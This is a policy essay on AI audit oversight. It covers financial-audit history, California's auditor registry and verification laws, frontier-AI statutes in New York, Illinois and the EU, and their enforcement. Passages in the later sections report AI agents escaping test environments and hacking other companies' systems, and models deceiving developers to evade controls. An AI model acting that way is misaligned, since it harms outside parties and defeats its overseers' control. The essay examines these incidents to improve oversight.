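If four of an audit's 40 results are false, a second team that repeats eight at random has a 61% chance of including at least one of them, and repeating 16 raises the chance to 88%. The team then has to recognise that the result is false. If a model solves 10 of 50 tasks for one team and 15 for the other, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, even if both teams ran the same test properly. Repeating tests is therefore a good way to catch fabricated results, but it often can't distinguish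 slight shading from chance.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Financial auditing relied for decades on licences and on firms reviewing one another. That system failed with Enron, an American energy company that hid debts and losses in partnerships, some run by its chief financial officer.

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's in-house accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Andersen took him off Enron matters after the client complained.

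Enron went bankrupt that December. A few weeks later, a rival firm, Deloitte, finished its regular peer review of Andersen and gave the firm a clean report. The review hadn't covered the Enron audit. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but Andersen had stopped auditing public companies years earlier.

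Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, required the partner in charge to leave the audit after five years, and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. If a company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit at the auditing firm within the previous year, the firm can't audit that company.

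The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with it. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years, and review the files from some of their audits. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing these companies. Its inspections replaced reviews by competitors, who might want leniency in return the next year, with reviews by people who don't work for any audit firm.

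### What inspections improve, and what audits still miss

There is fairly good evidence that these inspections make auditors more careful. Some foreign governments, including China's for many years, kept the board's inspectors out, so some auditors of foreign companies listed in America could be inspected and others couldn't. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared the two groups. Auditors who could be inspected more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The groups hadn't differed in this way before inspections became possible.

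In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) studied auditors' opinions on clients' internal controls. When inspectors found more faults in this part of an auditor's work, the auditor became more likely to criticise the controls of clients whose accounts were wrong. Neither study was an experiment like the one in Gujarat, and both measured quality indirectly, but their findings agree. The first also suggests that the mere prospect of an inspection has an effect.

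Inspectors still find many audits in which the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. These made up 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they are riskier, so the average audit is probably better. A lack of evidence in the audit also doesn't mean that the client's accounts were wrong.

Deliberate fraud is much harder for auditors to find. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2024*, external audits had uncovered 3% of about 1,900 cases, while tips had uncovered 43%. Many of these cases were thefts by staff, which financial audits are not mainly meant to find. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds at large companies come to light in normal times. They compared Andersen's former clients with other companies. After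 Andersen collapsed, all of its clients needed new auditors and came under extra scrutiny, which made their old frauds more likely to surface.

Auditors can also cheat the inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the oversight board planned to inspect. One source was a former board employee whom the firm had hired. KPMG staff then reworked some of the files, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission shut down a smaller firm, BF Borgers, which was registered with the board. The commission said BF Borgers staff had copied the previous year's records, changed the dates and presented them as new work. The firm's sham audits and reviews had gone into more than 1,500 filings.

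A file copied from last year can look good, so inspectors need evidence from outside the auditor's control. For AI, that could be the developer's record of when the auditor logged in, how many tokens it used and which version of the model it tested. If the auditor reports 500 test runs but the developer's system shows 40, the auditor should have to explain the difference. If the developer and auditor were colluding, only a rerun of the tests by someone else would help.

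### California's auditor registry

In September 2026, California became the first American state to require AI auditors to register. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

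This definition leaves out much of today's safety testing. A voluntary test of whether a model can break into a company's network probably isn't a covered audit, because no California law requires it. The test might be covered if a large developer's own safety framework promises outside testing, since SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. METR and similar evaluators may therefore need to register for some jobs but not others.

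To register, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, its certifications, the laws it audits against and a description of its procedures, from which it can redact trade secrets. The agency publishes this information with a statement that registration isn't a state endorsement. The auditor must also show its registration number in all its advertising, and some customers will surely mistake the number for a mark of quality despite the agency's statement.

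The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. An auditor can't take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count. It also can't audit a system that it designed, built or ran for the client. For example, a consulting firm that set up a developer's monitoring system couldn't audit that system.

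The 12-month rule applies to the developer's former employees. If an engineer had material responsibility for a monitoring system until March 2029, an auditor can't assign that engineer to audit the system before March 2030. A former colleague who had nothing to do with monitoring could audit it immediately, which is reasonable when so few people have the skills.

The law is much weaker on moves in the other direction, from auditor to developer. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor can sign a lenient report and ask the developer for work as soon as the audit ends. Legislators should restore the 12-month ban, at least for whoever leads the audit.

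Every audit report must state the audit's scope, the results and the evidence behind them, possible remedies for each deficiency, and whether the developer followed its own safety rules. It must also state what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. That requirement is excellent because it makes mandatory a disclosure that many evaluators now make voluntarily. The auditor signs and dates the report and keeps it, with the supporting documents, for at least ten years.

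However, the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company it audited. The agency can investigate an auditor after receiving a complaint, but the law doesn't establish routine inspections or require anyone to repeat a test. A developer that has received a generous report is unlikely to complain about it. The auditor's employees are the most likely to complain, and the law forbids auditors from silencing or punishing staff who report violations.

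If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General or another authority. It must first give written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Removal would be a severe penalty for a firm that gets most of its income from compliance audits. A giant consultancy with a small AI practice might be hurt less by losing that work than by the embarrassment.

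The law has separate provisions for licensed accountants. It treats them as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's standards and their report covers the required subjects. California's accountancy board investigates them if something goes wrong. This spares accountants from following two sets of rules, but someone skilled at checking financial controls may not know how to test what a model can do.

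### Independent verification organizations under SB 813

The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary status above registration. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to set criteria for designating auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must then consider whether each applicant can assess a model's risks, employ enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the developer's control. An IVO can charge the developer a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

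The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity, failure to follow appropriate standards, and any conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. This is a good list, and an IVO's annual reports will give the agency some of the evidence needed to apply it.

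The IVO's first annual report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation and goes to the agency and the legislature. It summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes to the information in its application, or to its governance or funding, if the latter affect its independence. The IVO can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies each redaction, as far as security allows, and keeps the full version for five years. But it doesn't have to report how many audits it did, how many clients failed, or how often a later incident proved it wrong. Legislators would learn more about its work from those three numbers than from a summary of its methods.

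According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish both minimum standards for compliance and more demanding safety standards for AI auditors to use. The enacted law has no commission and doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO, though a company that hires one may be able to cite the audit in a lawsuit.

### When the registry opens

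The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18, sets a deadline of May 1, 2027 for the criteria and procedures for IVOs and December 1, 2027 for the registry. Published accounts differ on when auditors can start to register. A law-firm summary on Mondaq gives the May date in its discussion of the registry and the December date in its list of deadlines.

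| Step | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and procedures for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Registry of auditors | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered audits | January 1, 2029 | No change |

The governor can hurry his own agency, but the order doesn't require auditors to register any earlier. An unregistered auditor can lawfully keep working for 13 months after the registry is due to open. During that time, customers could ask why an auditor hasn't registered.

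The same order called for recommendations from the agency by November 16, 2026, including on whether IVOs should work inside the largest developers and verify their safety frameworks. The agency met the deadline with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom released it two days later. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names the four outside experts who advised on it: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

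The report proposes turning the voluntary title into a licence, which the state could revoke if an IVO lost its independence or expertise. IVOs would turn state standards into tests, assess the largest developers continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would consider assigning evaluations itself. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

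Giving the regulator unredacted findings would fix the biggest gap in AB 1405, because the regulator could see a bad audit without waiting for a complaint. Having the state assign auditors would remove their main reason to be lenient. The report also suggests funding a public computing service with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. This smaller proposal would work against the other two, because a developer could save money by buying a smaller audit. A charge based on the developer's revenue would raise the same sum without that incentive.

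None of this is law. The legislature returns on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. The podcast host Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a law passed next year wouldn't normally take effect until January 2028.

### An oversight board for AI auditors

California's September laws provide for registration and a form of accreditation, but not for routine inspection or repeated tests, the checks with the best evidence behind them. Brundage and colleagues propose filling this gap with a body like the accounting oversight board, but for AI auditors.

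Their four assurance levels would give such a body a definite standard to inspect against. An auditor that claims level 2 should have examined the company as a whole and used non-public records. If its file contains only the company's slides and some remote test results, the inspector can downgrade the audit to level 1 without having to decide whether the model is safe.

The board would have to work much faster than its financial counterpart. Companies close their accounts once a year, while a leading AI developer may release a new model after two months. An inspector who came once a year could be criticising an audit of a model that nobody uses any more. Sarbanes-Oxley also keeps inspectors' criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. In AI, a period that long could hide an auditor's weakness through several releases. A limit of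 30 to 60 days would be better.

Inspecting every important file wouldn't cost much by the industry's standards. At $2,000 per person per working day, four inspectors who spend two weeks on a file cost $80,000, about 3% of the $2.5 million a year that a team of five costs at the same rate. Rerunning tests would cost more because of the computing, so the board should rerun a random sample and any test whose result decided whether a model could go on sale.

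The KPMG case suggests two further rules. Inspectors should have to wait at least a year before joining an auditor or a developer. Auditors should also deposit a cryptographic hash of the complete file on the day they sign their report, so that nobody can rework it after learning that inspectors are coming.

### Objections to checking auditors this way

Critics worry that auditors who compete for clients will do so by being lenient, as the credit-rating agencies did before 2008. Licensing alone doesn't prevent this, since all the licensed auditors could lower their standards together. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments license competing private regulators and judge them by results. This works only if the government can measure the results. Financial regulators can count bankruptcies and restated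 accounts, but an AI catastrophe might happen once or never, and until one happens a lenient auditor could have a perfect record. Repeated tests produce evidence much sooner, and having a third party assign auditors removes the incentive to win clients through leniency. If a state can do only one of these at first, it should begin with assignment, which needs fewer experts.

Another worry is that official standards will fix testing methods in place while the science is still young. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that lawmakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. Any rule that names particular tests risks becoming outdated. For example, a law that required the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test would already be out of date, because a model solved it on first use.

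The state can avoid this by regulating how auditors work and leaving the choice of tests open. A duty to keep logs, disclose gaps in access and refuse fees that depend on the result won't become obsolete when the next model comes out. AB 1405 mostly follows this approach. Its requirement that auditors use widely recognised industry standards applies only where appropriate ones exist.

That flexibility leads to the opposite complaint. According to Citizen Portal's account of a legislative hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft premature and warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage inconsistent or questionable audits and create distrust. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its concern is reasonable. California has no inspectors now, but it could reduce the problem by having inspectors review each auditor's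 files and listing their findings next to the auditor's name.

Audit rules may also differ from state to state. Virginia enacted a framework for IVOs in April, according to Legilist's *HB 797* (2026). California later adopted standards for outside audits that the governor's office called the nation's first, CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported. Illinois will require audits from 2028. An evaluator with 30 staff can't easily satisfy three sets of rules, and it would be harder still if all 50 states wrote their own.

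SB 813 directs California's agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, and to accept audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. This would reduce paperwork, but it could also let auditors qualify in whichever state has the weakest requirements. States should share the underlying test records and inspection results, and each should decide whether that evidence is good enough. A single federal system would be simpler, but it should be at least as strict as the state systems.

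The last objection is that large firms will crowd out the specialists who understand AI best. In accounting, a similar loss of small firms did some good. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors left the public-company market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These auditors were worse on average than those that stayed, and their clients got more rigorous audits from the firms that replaced them.

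AI is likely to be different, because some of its most capable evaluators are small and registration fees could hurt them badly. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The enacted law lets the agency set fees high enough to recover its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors shared the bill equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. That would be a minor expense for a large accounting firm, but it might force a small nonprofit to close. The agency should base fees on each auditor's revenue from AI audits. It should also let a specialist qualify for one kind of work, such as biological testing, without showing that it can audit a whole company.

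## Legal duties of developers and how they are enforced

A registry of auditors does little good if developers don't have to hire an auditor, and neither of California's September laws requires them to. Developers' own duties come from the laws that California, New York and Illinois have each passed on the most powerful AI models, and from the European Union's AI Act. Between them, these laws punish a developer for failing to test a model, breaking its own safety framework, making false or misleading statements, or refusing access or an audit.

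Suppose a developer mishandles its evaluation of whether its model can break into a business's network. It gives the model twenty minutes and no hacking tools, omits three successful break-ins from its system card, and never tests the team of fifty agents it later sells.

| Conduct the law punishes | Biased: the twenty-minute test | Selective: the three missing successes | Incomplete: the untested team |
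|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to test (EU) | Yes, if the test falls short of the state of the art | No | Perhaps, though the rules cover models more clearly than products built from them |
| Breaking its own framework (California, New York, Illinois) | Only if the framework promises more effort | Only if the framework promises to report every run | Only if the framework covers teams of agents |
| False or misleading statements (California, New York, Illinois) | Only if the developer describes the test as better than it was | Yes, unless it reasonably believed the runs were faulty | Rarely, because it said nothing about the team |
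| Refusing access or an audit (Illinois, EU) | No, but an outsider with access can see the method | No, but an outsider can find the runs in the logs | No, but an outsider may notice the gap |

### What the four laws require

The three American laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires such a developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators. By the day it releases a model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part, which it can do in a system card.

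New York's version is slightly more demanding. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add its own reporting requirements. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

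Illinois went further by requiring an independent audit every year under SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state with this requirement.

The EU's AI Act covers more models because its threshold is a tenth of the American one. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

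| Law | Dates | Who can seek or impose a penalty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Attorney General, through the courts | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Attorney General, through the courts | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Attorney General, through the courts | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
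| EU, AI Act | Duties since August 2, 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties in the table apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold also breaks the law if it misleads the public about catastrophic risk, but none of the three states sets a fine in that case.

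### Failing to test

None of the three American laws specifies a test that a developer must run. They require the developer to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so a developer whose framework includes little testing can comply by summarising very little.

The AI Act is the only one of the four that directly requires testing. A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including documented attempts to make it misbehave. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of a Code of Practice for meeting these duties, allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. In Europe, the invented developer would have trouble defending its evaluation, because a failed twenty-minute attempt at hacking rules out almost nothing.

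The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer can go without them if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if the developer can't secure qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators who take part must get adequate access, which may include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

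The first exception rightly avoids wasting scarce experts' time on testing minor updates from scratch, and the second rightly spares a small company from cancelling a release because every qualified evaluator is busy. But a developer could easily qualify for the second exception by asking late, because there are so few qualified evaluators. If it invites four specialist groups to do a month's work in the week before launch, all four will probably refuse. The Commission should ask to see the invitations, including the fee and time offered, before it accepts that the developer's efforts were reasonable.

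The first exception could let risk build up in small steps, so a developer that relies on it should compare its new model with the last one that outsiders tested, even if it has released others since.

The Code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025. It must still evaluate its most capable models, but the Code's rule on outside evaluators doesn't bind the company.

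### Breaking one's own framework

American law gives companies more freedom to decide what to promise, but penalizes them if they break those promises. Legislators therefore do not have to specify tests that may soon be obsolete, and documents that companies wrote voluntarily become legally binding.

The first public dispute over such a duty began within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that watches AI companies, alleged that under the framework this risk level required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's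 claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI said it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the report that accompanied the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its internal experts' judgement.

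The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As far as is publicly known, no court has ruled on the argument. The state can look into a complaint and drop it without telling anyone, so the lack of a lawsuit doesn't show that officials agreed with OpenAI.

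OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant. But it published its clarification together with the model that benefited from it, so the clarification deserves much less weight than one published before the tests. SB 53 does little to prevent this. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could change a rule on launch day and justify it a month later. If it calls the change a clarification, it may argue that this duty doesn't apply.

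The dispute also shows why a company might prefer a vague framework. SB 53 excuses some false statements that a developer makes in good faith, but it has no similar exception for violating a framework, and a vague framework is harder to violate.

Developers' promises of outside testing are already worded so loosely that it is hard to prove a breach. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy, under which evaluations will be "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate", a qualifier Google DeepMind also uses. OpenAI promises to work with outsiders "when available and feasible". If one of these companies released a model without any outside test, a prosecutor would have to prove that a test was appropriate or feasible, words the company used in its promise without defining them.

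Legislators could fix this by setting minimum requirements for each framework. These could include a named threshold for each catastrophic risk, a stated level of testing effort, and an outside test of any model that comes close to a threshold. Companies would still choose the tests.

### Misleading statements and silence

All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. In the invented case, leaving three successful break-ins out of the system card probably violates both the ban on misleading statements and the duty to summarise results, if the break-ins relate to a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

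The exception for good-faith statements applies only if the statements were also reasonable in the circumstances, which is a good way to separate honest error from negligence. If a manager claimed that test runs were faulty, a log entry recording a server crash would be a strong defence. The exception would not cover a manager who sincerely believed the runs were faulty but never checked.

The EU approaches false information differently. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to supply requested information properly. This covers what a developer gives the regulator on request, which can differ from what it tells the public.

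The law is much harder to enforce when a developer sells a team of agents without testing the team. The system card contains no false statement about the team because it doesn't mention the team at all. The logs contain no bad results for the team, and the developer may never have promised in its framework to test teams. An Attorney General would have to argue that a sentence such as "testing found no serious hacking risk" misled readers because they would assume it covered the product on sale.

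Courts have drawn a similar line in securities law. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under one of the main anti-fraud rules over a pure omission, though they can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. That decision doesn't bind a state court interpreting an AI law, but a judge may well find the distinction persuasive. A developer that writes "we tested the model alone and did not test teams of agents" is honest and safe from liability, but one that writes nothing about hacking may be almost as safe, even though its readers learn less.

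Developers have an incentive not to test for dangers, because they only have to summarise the results of tests they have run. Employees are most likely to know when a company has skipped a test it should have run, and the laws protect some of them if they report the omission.

New York's new office could reduce the problem without another vote in the legislature, because it may consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could require every large developer to list the ways it sells or uses a model, and to say whether it tested each one and why. A developer that left a team of agents off the list would then have filed an inaccurate document, which is much easier to punish than a failure to disclose something no rule required.

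Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The definition is narrow and mostly covers deaths, injuries and very large losses, along with cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count, which makes sense because developers would otherwise have to file a report every time such a test worked.

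The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models may fall outside this definition, since it caused no known injuries or losses on that scale. The state would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI in the required way. Developers may therefore have no clear duty to report a serious testing failure, even one that receives worldwide news coverage.

### Refusing access or an audit

A right of access for outside auditors is the best legal remedy for a developer's omissions, because an auditor can notice gaps that the developer doesn't mention. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must give its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend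 on the result.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, describe any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the audit method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary.

This is the strongest audit rule in the three states, but it has several weaknesses.

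The audit checks whether the developer complied with the law, which mostly means whether it followed its own framework. If the framework doesn't require tests on teams of agents, an auditor can report full compliance even if no one has tested the fifty agents. A good auditor would still mention the gap, but the law doesn't require it.

The developer also chooses the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The law penalizes only developers, so an auditor doesn't risk a fine under it for signing a lenient report.

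Illinois law protects auditors' access to developers' files less than it appears to. It lists failing to have an independent audit as a violation, but not refusing to hand over a particular file. To act on a refusal, the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without the file isn't the audit the law requires. The auditor also doesn't have to list what the developer refused. Illinois should copy California's AB 1405 and require auditors to report any material gaps in their access.

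A developer may also make the auditor work on its premises and forbid note-taking or copying. These precautions protect secrets but can leave a later inspector with nothing to read. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. It would be sensible to make it keep the evidence too, sealed and available to the state.

Even the state may see only part of the report. The developer sends the state a redacted copy, and the law gives the Attorney General access to the report "with redactions" on request. The state could obtain the redacted parts through a lawsuit, but officials would need enough evidence to start one. They should get the unredacted report from the start, since the law already exempts the report from public-records requests.

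The EU gives its regulator, the European Commission, far more direct power. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on July 20, lets it demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. That can include every level of access the provider's employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Otherwise, the provider could read the evaluators' prompts and guess what they suspect.

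The Commission can appoint outside experts to test AI models. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or resources with an AI provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. If they did, Europe would lose many of the people who know how to test these models. The provider whose model is being tested can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but it can't choose a replacement.

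In an urgent case, the Commission can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider broke the law. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to grant access to a model. It doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous.

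### What a violation costs

A product that brings in $1 billion a year earns about $19 million a week. Suppose proper testing would delay its launch by a week, and skipping it leads to three violations: a misleading system card, a missing summary and a breach of the developer's framework. California could recover at most $3 million. New York and Illinois could each recover up to $7 million if the courts treat the second and third violations as later ones. Together, the three states could recover at most $17 million, less than a week's revenue, and only after discovering the violations and winning in court.

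The comparison leaves out that a delay may only postpone revenue and that courts could count each misleading sentence as a separate violation. A lawsuit also brings bad publicity and forces a company to hand over internal documents, which it may fear more than the fine.

The European maximum fine is much higher. It is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, which is enough to change a decision about a launch date.

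American states should also make fines rise with revenue, and they should set minimum contents for frameworks at the same time. Higher fines alone would give companies even more reason to promise nothing specific.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

No federal law imposes this kind of duty yet. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require an assessment of each large developer every six months. Independent verification organizations licensed by the Department of Commerce would verify that the developer is reducing catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as a proposal this autumn. Like the federal whistleblower bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

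Developers have recently released models so quickly that a model could go unassessed if assessments happen only every six months. The bill would work better if it also required an assessment for each major release.

A federal law might replace some of the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule for reporting incidents. Illinois is stricter and will accept a federal standard in place of its own law only if that standard requires independent audits at least roughly as demanding as the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and fails to meet it violates the Illinois law.

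The federal approach currently relies on promises. The White House accord of September 2026 includes promises of outside assessment but has no formal enforcement. A company that breaks these promises might face embarrassment or the government's displeasure.

State law could make such a promise binding. If a large developer includes the promise in its safety framework, California can fine the company for breaking it. The ban on misleading statements may also apply if the developer falsely claims to have kept it. One sign of how seriously a company takes the accord is whether its framework now promises outside assessment without the qualifier "as appropriate".

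### Enforcement so far

Europe may be the first to use the new powers against a leading developer. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

The companies may have a legal defence, because the AI Act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the exemption covers these incidents. If they are right, the Commission would have little power over some of the riskiest things a developer does. But the exemption was meant to protect research from product rules, and it is hard to see why it should cover harm to another company's computers.

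American states have mostly relied on older laws. On June 1, 2026, for example, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims under product liability law, negligence, and deceptive and unfair trade practices. The state wants civil penalties and an order barring OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent.

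Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, accusing the company of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Eight more state attorneys general sued in October, alleging that OpenAI had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

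The older laws may cover omissions better than the new ones do. The Federal Trade Commission's definition of deception includes omissions that are likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important, and Florida's consumer law gives that definition great weight. A state could argue that a company deceived parents by advertising a chatbot's safety features without mentioning known dangers. The state wouldn't need to show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But because these laws protect consumers, they fit less well when the missing test concerns a model that only the developer's own staff use.

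### How New York City's audit law failed

New York City has already tried to make companies publish independent audits of AI. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers using it must get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit.

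The low count doesn't prove that the other 373 broke the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool is covered if its output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule them. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score no more weight than a candidate's experience, conclude that the law doesn't apply, and publish nothing. It doesn't have to disclose this conclusion to anyone, so outsiders can't tell a lawful exemption from a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

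The same discretion may have made the published results look better. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio is 0.67, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover them. The public record can't show how much, if any, of this selective reporting took place.

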